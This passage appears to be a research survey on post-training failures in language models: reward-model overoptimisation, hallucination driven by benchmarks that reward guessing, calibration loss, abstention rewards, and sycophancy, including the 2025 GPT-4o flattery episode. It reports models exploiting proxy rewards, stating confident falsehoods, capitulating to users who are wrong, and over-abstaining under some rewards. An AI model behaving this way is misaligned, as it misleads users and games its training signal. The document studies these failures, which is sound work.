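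The experiments fit this account. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that an ensemble with a small KL penalty kept the gold score close to its best level through 10,000 steps of PPO, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Averaging might be expected to reduce the noise from random label errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members had been pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

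Even reward models from different families can have the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues scored each response with both the Qwen-based and the Llama-based model and used the lower score. The policy's responses grew to an average of 728 tokens, and its win rate fell to 61.4%, below the 66.6% it reached with one reward model and no remedy. Neither reward model could check facts, and using the lower score didn't change that. A length penalty led to an even lower win rate of 60.4%.

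*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compared several remedies on one small benchmark, using a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares responses within a group instead of using a value model. Each score is the highest gain over the starting policy during training, as measured by a separate gold model.

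| Training reward | Highest gold gain |
|---|---|
| One reward model, PPO | 1.20 |
| One reward model, GRPO | 1.27 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| Average, minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Worst plausible reward | 0.79 |
| Worst plausible regret | 1.43 |

The "worst plausible reward" method assumes that the proxy is wrong in whichever way hurts the policy most. The safest response is to spread probability over many answers, including poor ones, so the policy gives up much of what the proxy got right. The regret method compares the policy with the best alternative under the same assumed error, so it makes more use of the proxy's ranking. Wang, Liu and Blanchet proposed the regret method themselves and used a stronger reward model to tune its settings. They also compared the methods at their best points in training, which a developer without a gold model couldn't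 identify. A method that lowers peak quality but prevents a later collapse may still be better for a long training run.

A single reward model may provide some of an ensemble's benefit. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages one model's scores over several wordings of the scoring instruction and over repeated passes that randomly switch off parts of its final layer. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the gold score rose throughout training with this method, but peaked and then fell with an ordinary reward model. Averaging over six instructions takes about six times as much computation for scoring.

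### What a gold model leaves out

Most of these results define true quality as another model's score. This makes the experiments affordable but leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this difference as a second source of overoptimisation that their setup can't capture. If human raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer, more such answers will look like an improvement in any experiment that uses the raters' choices as the measure of true quality.

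The gold model can also be wrong. In the riddle experiment, best-of-n with 30,000 samples selected an explanation of how potholes let in water and damage vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. Heavily optimised responses may differ from the training data of both the gold model and the proxy, so the gold scores are least certain where the curve turns down. If the two models share a weakness, quality could start to fall before the gold score does. Wang and colleagues checked their gold models against AI judges from another model family and found that the two agreed on about 86% of pairs, but the judges may have weaknesses too.

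Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might stop holding once policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model. The policies they studied were too weak to do this.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, measured the gains with human ratings instead. They used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories in which several people had rated each item. Instead of training a policy, they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small changes they derive

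gain ≈ A · d + B · d²

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of a and −B in place of b. A is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, and the standard deviation of the ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the predicted gain from A alone is 0.22 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.10. B measures how the curve bends, so two proxies with the same correlation can give different gains. Choi and colleagues estimated both constants from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the other 70% more accurately than with A alone.

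They tested the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, where a negative B means that gains are slowing, not that quality will eventually fall. Choosing the better-scoring of two responses already produces a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. The human ratings therefore support the beginning of the curve, but evidence for its shape at the KL divergences reached in training still comes mainly from gold models and AI judges.

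## Why do models give wrong answers with confidence?

Language models often give an exact but wrong date when asked for an obscure person's birthday. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three tries. They argue that pretraining alone produces some false statements, and that later training keeps them because the usual tests reward guessing.

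### Facts seen only once

A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so apart from lucky guesses, a model can give a birthday correctly only if its training text contained it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a birthday will be missing from the text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be one the sample missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday is not in the text.

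For those people, the model has learned that a date comes next but not which date, so a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model trained on a large enough dataset will get at least about 20% of such facts wrong, even if every statement in the training text is true.

The proof uses the base model as a judge of truth. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and count a statement as "judged true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

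error rate ≥ 2 · (share misjudged) − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid responses to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, it is 2/364 if "I don't know" counts as valid. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one probability. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model that gave its likelier statements too much or too little total probability could lower its loss just by rescaling their probabilities. The model misjudges nearly half of the mixture for birthdays it has never seen, so nearly all the dates it produces for them are wrong.

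Hallucination isn't inevitable, because a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that every computable model must hallucinate on some inputs, but its proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know".

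The first part of the argument holds even if the model isn't confident internally. If the model gave all 365 dates the same probability, it would be perfectly calibrated, but whichever date it wrote would still read as fact.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in these cases, but most tests don't reward abstaining. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above 0, even if it is only 1 in 365.

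Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40, and the second guesses on them and gets 4 right. If a benchmark counts only correct answers, the second model scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge with a rubric that may still score an abstention below an answer containing errors.

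A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score of answering is p − k · (1 − p), which is positive only when k is less than p/(1 − p). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be

k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 · 0.2 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 3 · 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. With this penalty, the guessing model above scores 64 − 108 = −44, while the cautious one still scores 60.

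Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state the threshold in each question's instructions. They think separate hallucination tests would change little, because developers would still compete on benchmarks that reward guessing.

### Do training rewards resemble exams?

Although benchmarks are tests, they influence training because developers often choose their training recipes by benchmark scores, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3. The verifiable rewards used in training also usually score answers the same way benchmarks do. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard reward for short factual questions is one for a correct answer and zero for either an error or an expression of uncertainty.

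Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect directly in *TruthRL*. They took Llama 3.1 8B, already trained as an assistant, and trained it further on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with two versions of the reward. The first gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining, while the second gave 0 for abstaining. The table shows the average percentages across CRAG and three other question sets when the model had no documents to consult.

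| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| RL, abstaining earns −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| RL, abstaining earns 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, raising right answers by 4.6 points and wrong ones by 10.2. This happened because GRPO, the training algorithm, compares responses to the same question. If one response abstains and another is wrong, both earn −1, so training favours neither. If a third is right, training favours it over both, so abstaining never gains an advantage over another response. Imitation did even worse, probably because it taught the model to produce answers even when it lacked the relevant information.

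This supports the claim about verifiable rewards, but human feedback doesn't work like an exam. It may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. Of the two reward models that Wang and colleagues compared, only one favoured invented details. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, assume that people prefer assertive answers, but the study they cite for this is about sycophancy. Raters may well prefer a confident tone when they can't check the facts, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about verifiable rewards.

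Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't reward sounding sure. A model asked how long the Apollo 11 moonwalk lasted earns the same point for "Possibly two and a half hours, but I'm not sure" as for "Two and a half hours." The grading discourages abstention but puts almost no constraint on the model's tone or stated confidence.

### How post-training changes confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three of the ways a model can express confidence. Internal confidence is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Stated confidence is what it reports in words, such as "I am 80% sure". The third is behaviour, which includes hedging, tone and refusals. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly calibrated in another, and most users see only the text, not the token probabilities.

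The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Zero is the best score, but a model that is right 70% of the time can get it by always reporting 70% confidence, which doesn't help anyone find the errors. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. This score is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

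The best-known evidence on internal confidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, whose charts Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the pretrained model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less closely. Few developers have published such charts since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

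Newer evidence therefore comes mostly from open models. Huang and colleagues asked Tülu 3 8B the same 22,267 factual questions at each stage of its training and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
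|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose more than thirteenfold, from 63 to 852, but confident right answers also became almost four times as common. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, which better measures how much less a user could rely on high confidence. The trend is also more informative than the levels, because a three-token answer with an average probability of 0.95 per token has a total probability of only 0.86. The paper's counts also warrant some caution, because the same base model makes 63 confident errors in this comparison but 38 and 23 in others.

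The chat format accounts for a large part of the rise in confident errors, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise to changes in the models' weights. When they replaced the format with a bare question, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B. The format therefore accounts for about half of the increase over the base model in Mistral and 85% of it in Llama.

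They also suggest why DPO inflates confidence. If several raters labeled each pair, their disagreement would limit the gap between the two responses. Most pairs have only one label, so widening the gap always lowers the loss a little more. On facts the model doesn't know, this can raise an answer's probability without adding any knowledge. To test this, they capped the gap, with a lower cap where the reference policy was less certain. After one pass over the data, Mistral 7B made only 2.4% fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO. After eight passes, it made 35% fewer, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6% while ordinary DPO's fell to 43.8%. The unlimited gap therefore seems to explain the damage from prolonged DPO better than it explains the rise in confidence after a single pass.

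Asking the question again fails to expose many of these errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had confidently got wrong, and for 68% of the errors, the model repeated the same false name. Variation in meaning across a model's answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with a ranking score of 0.78 for base models, but only 0.51 after post-training.

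Base models aren't always well calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics for every base model it tested, and finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made their overconfidence worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that GRPO and related algorithms damage calibration in a similar way. GPT-4's good calibration was measured on multiple-choice questions with four options, which are much easier to calibrate than long solutions.

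The confidence that models state is often even less reliable. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, asked models to state their confidence in their answers to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Qwen3 4B was right 6% of the time with a calibration error of 0.82, so its stated confidence must typically have been nearly 90%. GPT-5 was right 44% of the time with an error of only 0.10, so post-trained models can do far better. Models may be miscalibrated partly because they rate their own answers too highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces much of the miscalibration to this bias, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

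### Rewards for abstaining

The simplest fix is to penalize wrong answers in the training reward. The second reward Wei and colleagues used gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, it cut wrong answers by 42.8 percentage points and right answers by 5.7. When the model could consult retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8% and right answers from 52.2% to 44.4%.

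The habit of abstaining carried over to the three question sets the model hadn't trained on. It did little harm in mathematics. On GSM8K, the model abstained only 2.7% of the time and was right slightly more often than before training. But on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, the model gave 8.2% right answers and 16.0% wrong ones when it had no documents, so it would have scored higher under its own reward by always abstaining.

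The reward for abstaining determines how cautious the model should become. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's probability p of being right is above (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested several values of r on Qwen3 4B, using MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions.

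| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so at r = −0.5 the model had no reason to abstain, and it never did. Before training, it answered every question and was right 67.5% of the time. Training at r = 0.3 lowered the share of wrong answers by 22 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of right answers by almost 20. That model is better for people who can't check the answers, while those who can are better off with the original. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

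These rewards can also make a model abstain too often. Granite 3.3 2B, a smaller model from IBM, abstained on 78% of questions at r = 0 and on all of them at r = 0.3. *KARL*, a paper on abstention unrelated to the search agent of the same name, describes how this can happen. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always earns more than the average reward. Once every response in a group abstains, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that group.

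The opposite failure occurs when a model almost never abstains before training, because training can't reinforce a response that never appears in the model's samples. On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training with r = −0.25 and never afterwards. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, in which Granite learned to imitate answers, a random 30% of them replaced with "I don't know". This version gave 35% right answers, 26% wrong ones and 39% abstentions after reinforcement learning, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong without the extra step. The extra step therefore removed far more right answers than wrong ones.

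*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* instead checks responses against retrieved documents, using a reward that favours expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which often concern obscure people and things, and on 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. It abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

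### Rewards for accurate confidence

A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one level of risk tolerance, and users differ in how much risk they will accept. Wu and colleagues first tried the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. They put a random threshold t in each training prompt and penalised wrong answers by t/(1 − t). This failed because Qwen3 4B abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

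They then had the model answer every question and state a confidence p, so that a user could hide any answer below a chosen threshold. To reward this, they averaged a rescaled version of the penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is

reward = 2p − p² for a right answer, −p² for a wrong one

At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 0.5, a right answer scores 0.75 and a wrong one scores −0.25. At zero, either answer scores zero, the same as abstaining.

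This reward equals one point for being right minus the Brier score, a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the true chance of being right is c, the expected reward is

2pc − p² = c² − (p − c)²

The second term is smallest when p = c, so the model does best by stating the true chance. A measure with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The first term grows with c, so the model also gains by becoming more accurate.

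Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B this way on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Compared with ordinary right-or-wrong training, the calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18, the ranking score rose from 0.79 to 0.90, and accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.5%. Such training may sometimes lower performance, however, since *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a noticeable drop with existing methods for training accuracy and calibration together.

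The same model's improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA's factual questions, where it still overestimated how much it knew. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok 4's 0.31. The ranking score rose from 0.56 to 0.70. If users hid every answer with a stated confidence below 50% and kept the rest, they would make the right decision on 54% of questions, up from 14%. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so hiding every answer would have been right 94% of the time.

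Supervised training on calibrated statements has a similar limit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this training cut the calibration error from 0.34 to 0.14 on subjects like those in training and from 0.47 to 0.25 on others. But on those other subjects, the ranking score fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less confident overall but slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When used as a starting point for reinforcement learning that rewards calibration, the same training improved both measures on average without lowering accuracy.

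### A separate check on each answer

Developers can also leave the answering model alone and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3 14B with thresholds of 65% and 85%. Stating the threshold in the prompt did little, and the model still answered 79% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, and got 43% of those answers wrong. The team ran twelve rounds of reinforcement learning with four versions of a penalised reward. No version was clearly better, because the differences between them varied so much from run to run.

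Terven and colleagues trained the separate selector, a copy of the model with a small set of extra parameters, on 8,000 of the model's own answers marked right or wrong. It did better than a filter that used the original model's estimate of whether its answer was true and was adjusted on 500 further questions. On TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. The selector still withheld answers to about 70% of questions, and some of those answers were right.

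The selector was trained only on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, it showed answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. The filter's error rate was higher, at 64%, but the selector still scored below a system that never answers.

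## Why do models agree with users who are wrong?

A model can abandon a correct answer when a user doubts it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 apologised for the error and named India instead, citing United Nations data. Researchers call this sycophancy. The usual explanation is that people reward agreement, so training on their feedback teaches models to agree. Studies of open models in 2026 suggest that this explanation is incomplete.

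### Three kinds of sycophancy

Deference means following a claim or opinion that the user puts in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. When users suggested a wrong answer but said they weren't sure, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants often praised a poem, an argument or a maths solution more if the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

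Capitulation means dropping an answer because the user objects, as GPT-4 did with the rice question. On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made.

Social sycophancy means excessively affirming the user's conduct or self-image. The term comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). A model can be socially sycophantic even when it disagrees with the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's words but may still tell them what they hoped to hear. Personal conflicts have no reference answers to check against, so researchers compare the model's verdicts with other people's.

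A model may also agree with a wrong user because it never had the right answer. To distinguish this from abandoning a right answer under pressure, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, first asked each question without pressure and then objected to the answer. Higher accuracy did not always make a model less likely to back down. In English, Qwen2.5 7B got 70% of TruthfulQA questions right but abandoned 64% of those right answers when challenged. In Japanese, it got 60% right and abandoned only 10% of those answers.

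### The evidence against preference training

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in a public Anthropic dataset, using 15,000 pairs of responses from which people had chosen the one they preferred. They had GPT-4 label how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model predicted the human choices from these labels with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement and truthfulness both raised a response's chances of being chosen, and agreement was consistently among the most predictive features.

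No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can magnify a bias this small. If agreeing with the user raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the best policy at β = 0.25 makes that response about 2.6 times as likely as an otherwise equal one that doesn't agree.

When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then made a second version of the reward model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n sampling selected more truthful responses with this version than with the original. The original reward model could therefore identify many of the more truthful responses, but by default it did not score them highly enough to be selected.

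Newer data also suggests a weaker and less uniform bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data could learn to favor agreement even where it is inappropriate.

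Shapira and colleagues explain that if raters favour responses that endorse a user's false belief, the reward model can learn to score agreement above correction. By the covariance result, optimisation then makes the policy agree more often. They found that agreement scored higher than correction on a non-trivial share of benchmark prompts. They also point out that optimisation can amplify an existing bias but can't create one.

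The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

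The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

Tests before the release had missed the problem. Scores on standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, just as the new reward did. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

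OpenAI changed several things at once and described its assessment as early, so the episode doesn't show what effect the ratings had on their own. It does suggest that rewards can limit sycophancy as well as encourage it, since the main reward signal had been limiting it.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preference training were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three models with a released version from every training stage. They used one test for each kind of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a maths or medical question. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with the user's opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise.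 All scores are percentages.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (capitulation) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
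| ELEPHANT (social) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. For social sycophancy, the large increase came during SFT.

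The 92% figure somewhat overstates the case on the opinion test, because a neutral model would score 50%. Tülu 3 scored 22.1 points above neutral before SFT, 34.8 after it and 42.0 after DPO, so pretraining and SFT together account for 83% of the excess after DPO, and SFT alone for about 30%. Olmo 3's largest rise on this test was 11.7 points, during the last stage. That stage used verifiable rewards, and there is no obvious reason why automatic checks would favour a user's opinions.

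Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They recorded a model's internal activations when it agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed, and took the average difference as a "direction" for sycophancy. Adding this direction to Tülu 3's activations raised an AI judge's sycophancy rating of its responses from 21.5 to 41.8 out of 100. Doing the same had a similar effect in SmolLM3 but almost none in Olmo 3. They also measured how strongly each dataset activated the direction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference examples scored about equally on average in two of the three models, but SFT supplied 7 to 43 times as many examples. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT.

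The amount of data is a weak indicator of its influence, because preference training contrasts two responses. In all three models, the preferred responses activated the direction more than the rejected ones did, as the usual explanation predicts.

These results also provide little evidence about the effect of human approval, because models supplied most of the preferences for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Much of the SFT data came from stronger models that had already been through preference training, and a model that imitates them could learn sycophancy that human feedback had caused earlier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

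### Do base models give in?

Base models scored between 59% and 78% on SycEval, which suggests that capitulation begins in pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) instead traced capitulation mostly to post-training, although they found deference in every base model. Their paper, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of five model lines.

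One study used multiple-choice questions to measure two quantities that a count of changed answers mixes together. The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one, in log-odds. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A suggestion with a push of 2 therefore overturns an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 5. If training raises the lead from 1 to 5, the model will look less sycophantic even though the push is still 2.

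Post-training raised the leads by a factor of about 2 to 20 but hardly changed the ranking of sources. Every base model gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who usually gets such things wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, the direction was the same in the released models and their base models in 196 of 200 cases. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so part of the effect wasn't deference.

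Yao and colleagues then challenged the models' answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. When the user instead wrote "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to the named wrong answer on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. For most of them, greater certainty made switching only slightly less likely.

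Tülu 3 was trained from Llama 3.1 8B, so both studies tested the same base model. A third study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), followed 30 lines of models through 741 versions, most of them saved during pretraining. The table compares the three methods.

| | Yang and colleagues | Yao and colleagues | Huang and Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Open-ended maths and medicine | Multiple choice | Moral cases with two possible verdicts |
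| First answer | The model's own | The model's own | Written by the researchers |
| Challenge | Four escalating rebuttals | One sentence, with or without an alternative answer | An opposing opinion or a bare objection |
| How they read the reply | AI judge | Probability of each letter | Probability of each verdict |
| Base models | Often give in | Mostly resist a bare objection | Usually give in |

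Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the kind of challenge they use. The rebuttals in SycEval escalate from a simple objection to claims of authority, false justifications and citations. Such rebuttals present the model with a claim, and base models defer to claims. When Yao and colleagues named an alternative answer, the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it about half the time, not far from its 59% rate on SycEval.

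Base models also change their answers when the user gives them no reason to. Huang and Cai included a control in which the user says only that they have been looking at the question again. In this control, Olmo 3 7B dropped the verdict 46% of the time at the end of its first stage of pretraining. Without such a control, researchers could mistake instability for sycophancy, and SycEval's open-ended conversations leave more room for instability than single-letter answers do. Huang and Cai subtracted these changes and still found capitulation before post-training in most model lines. But someone else had written the verdicts in their tests, and models may abandon those more readily than verdicts they generated themselves.

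Models labeled "base" also differ in how they were trained. An opposing opinion made Olmo 3 7B give in more often, and this effect grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, just as developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, the effect grew from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning. Instruction data can't be the whole explanation, because Apertus had seen some during pretraining without a lasting rise.

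The evidence suggests that models start deferring to users early in training. A base model may drop a correct answer when the user names another one, even without any special tendency to please people. Changing an answer after the user merely objects seems to depend more on later training, and models often do it by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training can then make models give in more or less often. Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both found that DPO reduced this behavior in Tülu 3, and each found an increase in an Olmo model. Most of these models have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Because their data, training method and length of training all change from one stage to the next, the studies can show when sycophancy appears but not which of these changes causes it.

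### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues studied how common social sycophancy is and how it affects people. They tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceptive or irresponsible acts. Forum users had judged all the Reddit posters to be in the wrong.

They report that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which probably means 49 percentage points more. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and models did so 48% more, with each model's result labelled as its difference from the 39%. The models therefore endorsed about 87% of actions if the increase is in percentage points, or about 58% if it is relative. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero by design, so a relative increase would be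 meaningless. The models' rate was 51% for those posts and 47% for the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which rounds to the reported 49.

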